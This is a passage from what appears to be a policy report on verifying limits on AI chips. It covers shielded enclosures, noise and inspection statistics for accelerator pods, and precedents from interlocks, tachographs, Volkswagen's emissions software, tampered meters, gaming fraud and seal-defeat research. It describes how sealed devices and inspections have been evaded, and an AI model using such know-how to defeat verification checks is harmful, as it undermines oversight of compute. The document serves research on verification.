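C is the capacity, or maximum data rate, in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, or the range of frequencies the signal uses, in hertz. S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. Real equipment always falls short of this maximum, so the formula gives a verifier a cautious estimate.

Suppose the verifier wants to limit a 1-gigahertz-wide radio channel to 1 kilobit per second. Then log₂(1 + S/N) must equal 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or one millionth. S/N is therefore 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 0.00000069, so the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. The ratio here is 10 × log₁₀(0.00000069), or about −62 dB.

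| Signal relative to noise | Capacity of a 1-gigahertz channel |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1 gigabit per second |
| 22 dB weaker | 9 megabits per second |
| 39 dB weaker | 180 kilobits per second |
| 62 dB weaker | 0.9 kilobits per second |

The verifier can reach 62 dB by combining shielding with added noise. If the noise is already 20 dB stronger than the signal, for example, the shielding has to provide only 42 dB. MIRI cites tests in which some enclosures built to the US National Security Agency's NSA 94-106 specification weakened radio signals by 100 dB. An enclosure around a pod would perform less well because it needs openings for air, power and many optical fibres.

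This addition works only if the noise reaches the receiver at full strength, as it would if the receiver were in another rack with its own noise generator. But MIRI places the generators inside the enclosure, so the wall weakens the noise as well as the signal for any receiver outside. The verifier might need a second noise source outside, or a wall that weakens the signal more than the simple sum suggests.

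Sensors would force a hidden transmitter to keep its signal weak. Because the verifier controls the noise, its sensors can detect signals despite it. The noise generator can pause at moments the owner cannot predict, or the sensors can use the exact noise pattern to subtract it. MIRI cites a demonstration with ordinary radios in which subtraction reduced the noise by 39 dB. If the owner could hide only signals weaker than the remaining noise, a 1-gigahertz channel would carry at most about 180 kilobits per second, and shielding would have to provide the remaining 23 dB.

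### Equipment around eight racks

MIRI's example encloses eight NVL72 racks with 576 accelerators in total. Each possible route for data has its own defences:

| Route | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Radio waves and light | Metal walls, metal sheets between racks, openings with at least two right-angle bends, noise generators and sensors |
| Power cables | Filters that block fast signals, with added noise and a sensor on each cable |
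| Optical fibres | The verifier's own transceivers, which convert the light to an electrical signal and back so that only the data passes |
| Racks, walls and metal pipes | Gaps between the racks and the enclosure, and electrical grounding for the pipes |
| Sound | Air between racks, vibration mounts beneath them, and sensors |
| Coolant | A transparent tank in which the liquid falls through air, breaking the continuous column |
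| Floor | A tempered-glass plate under each rack, which shatters if someone drills into it |

By MIRI's figures, a millimetre of steel would in theory weaken an 800-megahertz signal by more than 1,200 dB, so nearly all the leakage would come through doors and other openings.

Power cables are harder to protect. A filter has to let through mains electricity at about 60 hertz, but commercial filters typically also let through signals of several kilohertz. If the filter leaves a band of 10 kilohertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second. A pod's 64 power cables could then carry 640 kilobits per second in total, 128 times the 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example. To hold the whole pod to that lower rate, the verifier would have to keep the signal on every cable about 23 dB below the noise. MIRI expects noise and sensors to achieve this cheaply,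 but Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration as work still to be done.

Some of the other defences would be awkward to add to a working data centre. Technicians would have to lift every rack to put glass plates and vibration mounts underneath. Eight racks need roughly 24 litres of coolant per second, and the liquid would lose its pressure as it fell through the tank, so pumps would have to restore it. If time were short, MIRI would first defend against leaks through radio waves and power cables, which could carry a lot of data even without specially hidden hardware, and add the other defences later.

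Larger enclosures need fewer walls and filters but let more accelerators communicate unobserved. MIRI chose pods because a single pod can serve users without fast links to the rest of the data centre. However, 576 accelerators in one enclosure, at 10^15 operations per second each, could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's V3 in about 66 days without sending intermediate results through the wall. Enclosing each rack separately would extend this to 17 months but cost more.

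### The arithmetic of random inspections

Inspectors would look for hidden hardware and check that the defences still worked. They could quickly test an enclosure by switching on a noise source inside and measuring what leaked out. The verifier could also set its own electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles. Inspectors would have a record of the particles' random positions, so they could recognise a substitute.

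If a fraction p of all devices has been altered, and inspectors examine n devices at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of devices are altered, 300 inspections have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300), assuming that inspecting an altered device always reveals the alteration.

Inspectors will miss some alterations. If they recognise only a fraction d of the altered devices they examine, the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − p × d)^n. In the table, the share of altered devices, p, stays at 1 percent.

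| Share of examined alterations that inspectors recognise | Chance that 300 inspections catch at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 90% | 93% | 332 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Occasional inspection mistakes make little difference, but poor inspections are almost useless. The table may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent. Cankaya points out that a state could practise in secret on copies of the verification equipment. It might then use only alterations that the usual inspection never detects, however often it is repeated.

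A hidden communication device might also be rare. If an owner had altered only ten of a data centre's 25,000 server trays, inspectors who checked 300 random trays and missed nothing in them would have an 11 percent chance of finding an altered one. Repeating the inspection every month with a new random sample would raise the chance to 76 percent over a year. Frequent, unannounced visits are therefore more useful than a single thorough one at the start.

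More thorough methods are more likely to detect an alteration, but they cost more. Opening a server takes it out of service. X-rays can reveal differences between a component and a trusted reference, and Thiergart and colleagues also call for them in their draft standard. The most thorough method is to take hardware away and dismantle it completely. MIRI is not sure that even this would reliably expose the best-hidden devices, though it expects the owner's uncertainty about detection to be a deterrent.

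### What the materials estimate leaves out

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000–150,000 per pod, or $6–26 million for all 174 pods in the earlier example. A pod's eight racks cost $32 million at $4 million each, so the materials would add about 0.1–0.5 percent. This is well below the 1–2 percent that Petrie and Aarne thought owners would accept in ordinary circumstances.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what the power filters would cost. Manufacturers make most of them to order and assemble them by hand. MIRI based its lower figure on the cost of a filter's main components, doubled to allow for assembly and testing. Its prices assume mass production for AI data centres worldwide, so the first sites to install the system would probably pay more.

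Training pods would also cost more. An inference pod needs only a handful of transceivers to convert the signals on its optical links, but a training pod needs hundreds. MIRI estimates that these would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. Even 1 percent would be $320,000 per pod, more than twice the upper end of MIRI's estimate for materials.

The materials estimate excludes guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the equipment. Dismantling ten racks for inspection would put $40 million of hardware at risk, more than the cost of materials for the entire data centre. If 1 percent of racks had been altered, there would be less than a 10 percent chance that those ten included an altered one. A 95 percent chance would require dismantling about 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion. Destructive inspection is affordable only for cheaper components, and MIRI suggests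 choosing the ones with the best hiding places.

Experience with secure government facilities is another reason for caution. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, says in its security manual that controls on stray signals always cost more to add after a system has been designed or built. Thiergart and colleagues warn that organisations cannot add the strongest protections at short notice. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes purpose-built sites, which it says developers could build with proven technology. But these sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency services.

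These projects aim to protect secrets from thieves, so they need to stop much smaller leaks than MIRI does. That makes a cheaper retrofit plausible, but the cost estimate of less than 1 percent is rough and covers only the equipment for inference pods.

### An adversary that must stay hidden

MIRI's argument applies only to a covert adversary, which has to get past the walls, noise, sensors and inspectors every time it cheats. The verifier can keep adding imperfect defences until cheating is no longer worth the risk. A state that had openly left the agreement could remove the guards, switch off the noise generators and open the doors, so the enclosure could not enforce a limit.

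As with failed replay checks, an owner could blame a deliberate leak on an innocent fault, such as a badly closed door or a worn gasket. Better records would help settle such disputes. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could access. Aarne adds that such systems still lack the precise standards an agreement would need.

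MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that the owner cannot know which signals would go undetected. The owner could reasonably object, because the sensors would sit beside its most valuable models and might pick up confidential information. In Cankaya's later overview, the sensors would report only an alarm, and both sides would check that they worked as specified. The owner would then learn more about what the sensors could detect, which would weaken the deterrent somewhat.

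## The record of sealed devices in vehicles

Nobody has tried these designs in a working data centre whose owner wanted to cheat. The nearest evidence comes from vehicles, where authorities have for decades required devices that owners may not want. Drivers convicted of drink-driving breathe into alcohol interlocks before their cars will start, and lorries in Europe carry tachographs, which record drivers' hours. Volkswagen's emissions software is a different kind of case because the manufacturer cheated.

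### Alcohol ignition interlocks

An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired into a car's starting circuit. The car will not start if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and the driver must give further samples during the journey. In the United States, a court or licensing authority typically orders the device after an offence, and a private company installs it at the driver's expense. The driver then returns every month or two so that a technician can download the log, recalibrate the sensor and look for signs of tampering.

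GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research and found that ignition interlocks consistently reduce re-arrests for drink-driving while they are installed, but that the rate returns to its earlier level after removal. The *Ignition Interlock Report 2016* (2016) summarises a federal study of repeat offenders in which re-arrests were 66 percent lower among drivers with an interlock, but only 22 percent lower over the whole period, which included the time after removal.

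Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction* describes two trials that assigned drivers at random, because drivers who accept an interlock may be more careful than those who do not. In the first, with 1,387 drivers, the interlock reduced the risk of another alcohol-related violation by about 65 percent in the year it was fitted, but the benefit then disappeared. In the second, with 1,927 drivers, the risk was 36 percent lower during the two-year restriction and 26 percent lower in the two years afterwards. It is well established that interlocks reduce violations while they are fitted, but uncertain whether the reduction lasts after they are removed.

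The most detailed figures on evasion come from Washington State's traffic safety commission. According to WTSC's *Ignition Interlock Pilot Program Evaluation* (2012), 21 percent of drivers with an interlock tampered with it at least once, and those drivers made 11.6 attempts on average. These are only the attempts that somebody recorded. Even so, tampering was not the main way to avoid the device. For every 100 drivers who should have had an interlock:

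- 44 did not install one.
- 12 installed one and tampered with it.
- 7 installed one but started the car fewer than 20 times a month, so they may have been driving another car.

The last two groups may overlap. The gap is wider nationally. GAO cites a federal estimate that only 15–20 percent of people arrested for drink-driving install an interlock, though that figure includes people no court had ordered to install one.

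Data logs record much more misconduct than arrests do. GHSA (2023), the association of US state highway safety offices, found that 3.7 percent of interlock users in Washington reoffended. The figure rose to 63.1 percent when it also counted drivers whose time on the interlock was extended, often because they had failed tests or broken other rules. In Tennessee, including these drivers raised the figure from 1.7 to 11.5 percent. The data on extensions was fairly poor, so the difference between the two states may partly reflect their record-keeping.

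A clean breath sample in the log does not identify the person who gave it, so many newer interlocks photograph the driver during the test. Someone still has to act on the photographs and logs. AAMVA's *Ignition Interlock Program Best Practices* (2018), from the association of North American licensing authorities, describes police officers who were unfamiliar with the devices and their rules during traffic stops.

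For AI chips, Washington's experience suggests that accelerators without a device could be a bigger problem than broken devices. An owner could avoid the device by using undeclared accelerators, just as a driver could by using a second car without an interlock. Some states remove an interlock only after a period without violations. A verifier could similarly inspect a data centre more often until its logs had shown no violations for several months.

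The comparison is weaker on the means of attack. A driver usually works alone with simple tools, and wants a licence back from the authority that ordered the device. A state has its own laboratories, and no court can punish it for tampering by extending the restriction. The 21 percent figure is therefore useful evidence of how often people try to tamper, but not of how often a state would succeed.

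### Tachographs and their seals

EU law limits how long lorry and coach drivers may work without rest, and the tachograph provides evidence of compliance. It consists of a unit in the cab, a motion sensor at the gearbox and a cable between them. The digital version has been compulsory in new vehicles since May 2006. Its sensor encrypts the signal and is paired with one cab unit. An approved workshop pairs the parts, seals them and inspects them at least every two years.

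The European Commission listed the tachograph system's weaknesses in a 2011 impact assessment. The seals did not have to meet a common standard, so some were fragile or easy to forge, and anyone could buy fake ones online. Police organisations estimated that about 30 percent of tachograph offences involved interference with the motion sensor's signal. About 40 percent of tachograph fraud involved the cards that identify drivers, so much of the cheating, such as using another driver's card, did not involve tampering with the sealed hardware.

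The workshops were another weakness. About 30 percent of those that serviced the older analogue tachographs had been involved in fraud, and authorities tried to exclude those workshops from work on the digital ones. Audits rarely caught a dishonest workshop. Dutch inspectors had more success arriving just after a calibration and asking for a second one to compare with the first.

### How many lorries have altered tachographs

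Estimates of tampering depend heavily on how officers choose vehicles and how closely they examine them. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) stops lorries at random for its compliance surveys, which it reports in *Fleet Compliance Checks 2013/14* (2014) and *Commercial vehicle fleet compliance checks, 2020 to 2022* (2024). The traffic-police network ROADPOL (2021) reports results from two weeks of mass checks across Europe. German officials examined tachograph records specifically, according to *HGVs* (2016), a news report from the road-safety organisation ETSC.

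| Check | Selection | Vehicles checked | What officers found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British lorries, 2013/14 | Random | 2,703 | Any serious traffic offence | 9.5% |
| Foreign lorries in Britain, 2013/14 | Random | 2,682 | Any serious traffic offence | 11.3% |
| British lorries, 2020–22 | Random | 2,617 | Any serious traffic offence (263) | 10% |
| Foreign lorries in Britain, 2020–22 | Random | 2,540 | Any serious traffic offence (547) | 21.5% |
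| EU roadside checks, 2007–08 | Mixed | About 9 million | Tachograph misuse or manipulation (about 300,000) | 3% |
| European police week, October 2020 | Broad, not random | 206,304 lorries | Manipulation (321) | 0.16% |
| European police week, February 2021 | Broad, not random | 240,924 lorries | Manipulation (796) | 0.33% |
| German checks, 2015 | Targeted at tachograph records | 22,000 | Problems with the records (5,533) | 25% |

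None of the random checks counts tampering separately. In the 2013/14 survey, tachograph and drivers' hours offences made up about 60 percent of the serious traffic offences, which implies that roughly 6–7 percent of the lorries had such an offence. Tampering must be rarer than that, because some drivers exceed their hours and leave an accurate record. In 2011 the Commission assumed that 2 percent of the fleet was breaking the tachograph rules. It gave the number as 45,000 vehicles, although 2 percent of the six million vehicles it counted with tachographs would be 120,000.

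The German rate is about 75 times ROADPOL's rate for February 2021. Officers in the police weeks also checked speed, seat belts, loads and brakes, and a quick roadside look seldom reveals a hidden device. The German checks focused on the records, but some of the problems found may not have been manipulation. Neither figure is a good estimate for the whole fleet.

In trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, the Dutch transport inspectorate says that 5 to 30 percent of its inspections found manipulation. The rate rises when inspectors learn to recognise the latest method and falls when cheats switch to a new one. A verifier of AI chips could therefore easily mistake a run of clean inspections for proof of compliance.

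### Smarter tachographs and the compulsory retrofit

The EU has responded to tachograph tampering with several generations of equipment. Rules adopted in 2009 made motion sensors more resistant to interference and required tachographs to compare the sensor's signal with an independent source. Cheats adapted, and *Fraude met tachografen staat handhaving rij- en rusttijden in de weg*, from the Dutch inspectorate ILT, describes a criminal investigation in 2017 and 2018 that found altered circuit boards and software.

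The first "smart" tachograph became compulsory in new vehicles in June 2019. The second version also records border crossings automatically, sends data to roadside officers and has stronger protection against tampering, according to *Smart Tachograph 2*, a guide from RHA, a British hauliers' association. Reading data remotely from passing vehicles lets officers check far more of them. BALM, Germany's logistics and mobility office, carried out more than 1.25 million additional checks this way in 2024. Tampering has continued, however, and ROADPOL now trains officers to detect it in both versions.

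The EU did not wait for old lorries to wear out. It ordered owners to fit the second version to existing vehicles that worked outside their home country:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The EU adopts the retrofit requirement |
| 21 August 2023 | New lorries must have the second version |
| 31 December 2024 | Deadline for existing lorries with analogue or older digital tachographs |
| 28 February 2025 | End of the period without roadside penalties |
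| 18 August 2025 | Deadline for existing lorries with the first smart version |
| 1 July 2026 | Requirement extends to vans over 2.5 tonnes carrying goods across borders for payment |

The European Commission's *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2 in vehicles operating in a Member State*, a March 2024 note to national officials, estimates that each of the two lorry deadlines covered several hundred thousand vehicles. Owners had 16 months to meet the first deadline and 24 to meet the second. Nearly 80 percent of the vehicles could have received the new device at a routine inspection, with no extra workshop visit. Manufacturers had overcome possible shortages in late 2023, but the Commission was worried that many owners were not replacing the device at those inspections.

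That worry proved justified. In December 2024 the hauliers' organisation IRU warned that a significant number of operators would not be ready (*Member States reach consensus on grace period for tachograph retrofitting*, 2024). National governments agreed to spend two months informing drivers instead of fining them (European Commission, *Summary Report*, 2025). The summary does not give the number of lorries that missed the deadline. The August 2025 deadline took effect on schedule, but that does not show that every lorry complied.

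Compulsory retrofitting was still much faster than natural replacement. By 2010, four years after digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles, only about 1.5 million of the six million vehicles with tachographs had a digital one. In 2021–22 the share among vehicles checked at the roadside was 83 percent, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). This supports the case for retrofitting AI chips instead of waiting for new ones. However, of the five years between the law and the final deadline for lorries, three passed before the device was compulsory even in new lorries. An AI interlock that exists only as a prototype would probably face a similar delay, and it would have no established network of workshops to install it.

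Fitting a digital tachograph did not guarantee that anyone would examine its records. Between 2019–20 and 2021–22, the number of EU officers trained to analyse the devices fell by 15 percent, to 17,081, and the amount of analysis equipment available to them fell by 36 percent. Over the same period, offences involving recording equipment, which include faults and misuse as well as manipulation, rose from roughly 200,000 to 360,000. Checks at companies' premises found 3.8 offences of all kinds per 100 working days examined, compared with 2.1 at the roadside. Verifiers of AI chips should therefore budget for people to analyse the logs as well as for the devices.

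A data centre is easier to guard than a lorry. It stays in one place, inspectors can watch its doors, and a device inside can report continuously, whereas EU countries have to check only 3 percent of drivers' working days. But the verifier would still need the right to isolate a suspicious rack immediately. The European Commission's 2011 assessment mentions French cases in which officers found clear signs of fraud at night but could not have the lorry examined until morning. Drivers could remove the evidence overnight if their vehicles were not immobilised.

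Cheats sell the same manipulation devices to many hauliers, so lorry inspectors who find one can learn to recognise the rest. A treaty's inspectors might have no first example to learn from, because a state could develop a method for its own data centres and never sell it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Unlike hauliers and drivers, who tamper with equipment made by others, Volkswagen built the deception into its own product. Regulators approved diesel cars after laboratory tests on rollers. Volkswagen's engine software recognised the test conditions, ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen did not need to break a seal, because the weakness was a test predictable enough for the software to detect.

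Independent road tests exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments during ordinary driving. The results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well.

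Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator then ran its own tests and found emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation that month covered about 482,000 cars, some from the 2009 model year. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used in the deception.

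A guarantee processor could mislead a verifier in the same way. It could report accurately whenever it detected an inspector's test job and falsify its counts the rest of the time, while its seal stayed intact and its attestation showed the approved firmware. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing jobs at random from the owner's real work and comparing the processor's reports with readings from another supplier's power meter or network tap.

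Inspectors of AI chips would find it hard to reproduce two advantages the researchers had. The researchers could obtain the cars and drive them anywhere without Volkswagen's help, whereas inspectors would need a state's permission to attach instruments to its chips. Exhaust also directly measures what the law limits, whereas electricity use only loosely measures computation. Volkswagen confessed partly because regulators could keep its new cars off the American market, so a verifier would need some comparable way to put pressure on a state.

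## The record of meters, gaming machines and inspection seals

Electricity meters are more like devices in a data centre than tachographs are, because they stay in one place, on the property of a customer who would gain from altering them. Utilities can also compare the electricity they sent to a neighbourhood with what the meters there recorded, a check that lorry inspectors lack.

### Altered electricity meters in Malta and Puerto Rico

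In February 2014 Malta's energy minister announced that employees of Enemalta, the country's electricity company, appeared to have altered smart meters, which send in their readings automatically. The Malta Independent's *Government busts smart meter tampering racket* (2014) reports his estimate that theft of all kinds took 10 percent of the country's electricity and cost about €30 million a year. About 1,000 customers came under suspicion.

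The meters were sealed, and an Enemalta official said they were extremely difficult to alter without detection. Enemalta sent some to the Italian utility Enel, whose experts found nothing wrong at first but discovered the alterations after further work. Inspectors who spent a few minutes at each house would have been unlikely to find them.

A few insiders were enough to alter many meters. MaltaToday's *Second Enemalta employee admits involvement in smart meter tampering* reports that one man went to prison for two years after admitting to bribery and to tampering with 250 meters, and that Enemalta suspended ten employees. MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta head of accounts used tampered smart meter* reports that he more than halved his recorded consumption with an altered meter that stayed in his house from 2011 to 2014. The Malta Independent (2014) reported in September that the government had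 offered an amnesty to suspects who came forward and that police had charged a number of other customers.

The best-known American case is from Puerto Rico, where a utility asked the FBI for help in 2009. In a bulletin later obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2012), the FBI said it believed that employees of the utility and former employees of the meters' manufacturer were charging $300–1,000 to reprogram a home's meter and about $3,000 for a business's. They used the port that technicians use to diagnose faults, so they did not have to open the meter or break anything. The altered meters typically cut a customer's bill by 50–75 percent but kept sending plausible readings. Because the utility read them remotely, the fraud was hard to notice.

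When the utility checked a sample of its meters, about 10 percent had been altered. The FBI estimated that the losses could reach $400 million a year. The bulletin does not explain how the utility chose its sample, so the share among all its meters could have been higher or lower.

### What smart meters changed

Smart meters can still reduce losses overall. Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy* notes that for some utilities the meters ended decades of widespread theft. National Audit Office Malta's *Smart and RF meters’ contribution to more accurate and timely utilities billing* (2021) reports that apparent losses of electricity in Malta fell from 7.64 percent in 2009 to 1.42 percent in 2019. Apparent losses are electricity that customers use but the company does not bill because of theft, misread meters or poor estimates.

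The meters caused only part of the fall, since Enemalta also became much stricter about collecting money, and the 2014 investigation presumably removed many altered meters. The 2009 figure is lower than the minister's later estimate for theft alone, so either theft had risen or the two figures measure different things. Still, a fall of about four-fifths is good evidence that sealed devices can work reasonably well on a large scale, even after a serious fraud by insiders.

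The same project gave Malta's homes water meters that report by radio, but unbilled water stayed at around 30 percent of supply. The meters were prone to technical faults, and at a recent count 17,928 were flagged for inspection, many because they had sent the same reading at least twice, which can mean a broken meter or an empty house. A verifier with thousands of devices in data centres could face a similar backlog, and inspectors might not soon reach the few that an owner had deliberately stopped from reporting.

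Malta's metering hardware cost about €53 million, and the software and licences cost €78 million. Auditors found the project had not recovered all the money invested in it.

### Comparing the meters with the supply

A utility can detect theft by putting a meter on the transformer that supplies a neighbourhood and comparing its reading with the total from the customers' meters. Some electricity is always lost as heat in the wires. If the gap is larger than this loss can explain, somebody is using electricity that no customer's meter records.

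Suppose a transformer supplies 100 homes that each use 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and the wires lose another 30. The transformer's meter records 1,030 kilowatt-hours a day. If ten homes have meters altered as in Puerto Rico, the customers' meters record a total of 925–950, and the gap between that total and the transformer's reading grows from 30 to 80–105. The utility can then look for homes whose readings have dropped without explanation and temporarily install a second meter outside each one.

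The comparison works even if the utility does not know how the thieves altered the meters, and it also detects theft by people who run a cable around the meter. It is poor at finding a single thief, because one altered meter would produce a gap of about 35–38 kilowatt-hours, which an error in the estimated loss could easily hide.

A verifier could do the same in a data centre by comparing the meters on the racks with the meter on the building feed. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators, the 1,389 racks would draw about 167 megawatts. If the verifier could predict the power used by cooling and other equipment to within 1 percent of that total, the owner could hide at most about 14 unmetered racks. At 10^15 operations per second per accelerator, 14 racks would take about three years to perform 10^26 operations. The comparison would therefore be a good way to detect enough unmetered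 racks for a frontier training run, but not undeclared work on metered racks.

### Sealed boards and approved software in gaming machines

Casino regulators already do much of what a verifier of AI chips would have to do. A slot machine is a computer that stands on its owner's premises and earns money according to its program, so both the casino and its customers might want to change that program. The details vary between jurisdictions, but the usual protection has four parts:

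1. A laboratory examines the program before any casino may use it, and the regulator records the hash of the approved version.
2. The circuit board that holds the program sits in a separately locked compartment inside the cabinet. In many places the regulator also seals it with numbered tape.
3. Inspectors visit without warning, compute the hash of the installed program and compare it with the record.
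4. The casino's central system logs each time someone opens the cabinet, and tracks how much the machine takes in and pays out.

In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, defeated this system. His job included checking the software in gaming machines, and he altered the board's test equipment so that inspectors unknowingly installed hidden code in the machines they tested. Seals did not prevent this, because the inspectors were authorized to open the machines. An altered machine would pay out if a player inserted coins in a particular pattern. Investigators caught Harris in 1995, after an accomplice tried to collect a $100,000 prize from a keno game in Atlantic City whose numbers Harris had learned to predict.

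A later case involved Eddie Tipton, head of information security at an association that supplied number-drawing software to several US state lotteries. He had written some of the software, and he added code that made the winning numbers predictable on a few dates each year. Testing the numbers on any other day would have shown nothing unusual, just as Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory tests. A $16.5 million Iowa ticket bought in 2010 first raised suspicion, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

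Outsiders have also won money without touching the program. In 2014 a casino in St Louis noticed from its accounts that several older slot machines had paid out far more than they should have. A Russian group had studied machines of the same type and found that their random numbers followed a predictable sequence. A player who recorded a series of results with a phone could learn when to press the button. The seals were intact and the hashes were correct, because the weakness was in the approved program.

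This weakness matters for AI chips because several of the designs described earlier depend on unpredictable choices, such as which blocks of data an interlock authenticates or which accelerators an inspector examines. A state could study its own copy of a device for years, and if it learned to predict the device's random numbers, it could cheat only on the data or accelerators that would not be checked.

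There are no good figures for how many gaming machines people have altered, so these cases show how cheating can happen but not how often. In both the meter and gaming cases from Malta, Puerto Rico and Nevada, the people who altered the devices had worked with them professionally, and they took payment from customers or shared winnings with accomplices. This does not show that insiders do most of the tampering, because fraud involving many customers and accomplices is probably more likely to be discovered.

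The cases also do not show that the seals were strong. People who can use a maintenance port have no reason to attack a seal, and if someone defeats a seal without leaving evidence, there is no case to report.

### Johnston's tests of 244 seals

The best direct evidence about seals comes from Roger Johnston and colleagues, who spent more than 15 years trying to defeat them, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. They count a seal as defeated only if someone opens and reseals it, or replaces it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing.

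*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarises results for 244 seal designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. Johnston's team defeated all of them with tools and methods available to almost anyone. The paper's table covers the fastest attack on each design by one well-practised person.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
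| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to think of the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but an extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the average attack. A decade earlier, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reported that the same team had defeated all 94 designs it had tested by then. Those attacks took 4.3 minutes on average, but that figure covers every attack, while the later average covers only the fastest on each seal, so the difference does not show that seals got worse.

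According to Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, 19 percent of the 244 seal designs, or about 46, played a role in nuclear safeguards.

Some of the results are better supported than others. The team developed 393 attacks and proved only 7 percent of them in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7 percent fooled users in less formal tests. For 52 percent, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team had no users to ask about the remaining 34 percent and relied on its own judgement. It was also developing its own seals, so it had some interest in finding fault with existing ones. But even if a third of the attacks would have failed in practice, the results would still be poor for devices whose only purpose is to reveal tampering.

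Sixty percent of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 27 percent had feasible ones that were harder or more costly. Most of the simple countermeasures changed how people installed and inspected the seal rather than the seal itself. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that users and manufacturers almost never adopted even simple improvements.

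Better inspection has limits, however. Johnston and Garcia's team had demonstrated 289 attacks by the time of *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2002), and for about 15 percent of them it could not identify any technology that would detect the attack. Stricter inspectors also raise more false alarms, and accusing an honest owner can be as harmful as missing a dishonest one.

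Inspectors need to know what to look for. At a 2006 symposium, Johnston's team asked 71 tamper-detection experts to pick out packages that a college student had opened and closed again using simple methods. They did no better than chance. The test used consumer packaging, which is easier to tamper with than a purpose-built seal, but the experts knew they were looking for tampering.

These results suggest that the earlier inspection examples were optimistic. In the example with 100 opened accelerators among 10,000, the owner's chance of escaping notice would rise from about 6 percent to 74 percent (0.997^100) if the inspector recognised only one in ten broken seals instead of nine in ten. At 1.4 minutes per seal, one person would need roughly six hours to defeat ordinary seals on 252 trays, enough to reach about 1,000 accelerators.

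The enclosures proposed for AI chips should be harder to defeat than most of these seals. Only three of the first 94 designs were electronic, and the published results do not separately report on anything like a conductive mesh around a whole server. The tests also covered each seal alone, but Johnston and Garcia point out that people rarely use seals without guards, fences or alarms, and that the combined effect is very hard to analyse.

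### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston and colleagues think the usual kind of seal is fundamentally flawed because it has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or fit a new seal. They propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret that only the inspectors know and erases it when someone opens the container. The attacker then has nothing to hide and can't make a convincing copy. Hardware security modules work on the same principle when they erase their keys.

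One prototype seal, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the time and a code for that minute, then erases the codes for all later times. An inspector who opens the container can check the code against a list. The seal also reveals inspectors who skip the check, because they can report the correct code only if they have looked.

The "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest for accelerators resembles the "Town Crier" method, another of the team's ideas. Johnston and Warner acknowledge unsolved problems with such devices, including battery life, false alarms and attackers who get past the sensors. They also complain that almost nobody is interested in better seals.

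Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, also point out that the party likely to cheat under a treaty owns the building. Inspectors may therefore only be allowed to watch while the owner's staff fit the seals, and a technician could leave a seal partly open or swap it for another. The same could happen in a data centre if the owner did not want foreign inspectors to touch its servers.

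### Seals, cameras and visits in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked under these conditions for decades and has never relied on seals alone. The table combines the IAEA's own figures for 2023 with 2025 figures from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

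| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seals verified | 26,000 | More than 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | Nearly 1,400 |
| Verifications on site | 3,136 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Nuclear and environmental samples collected | 1,165 | Nearly 1,000 |
| Satellite images acquired | 1,768 | More than 2,800 |

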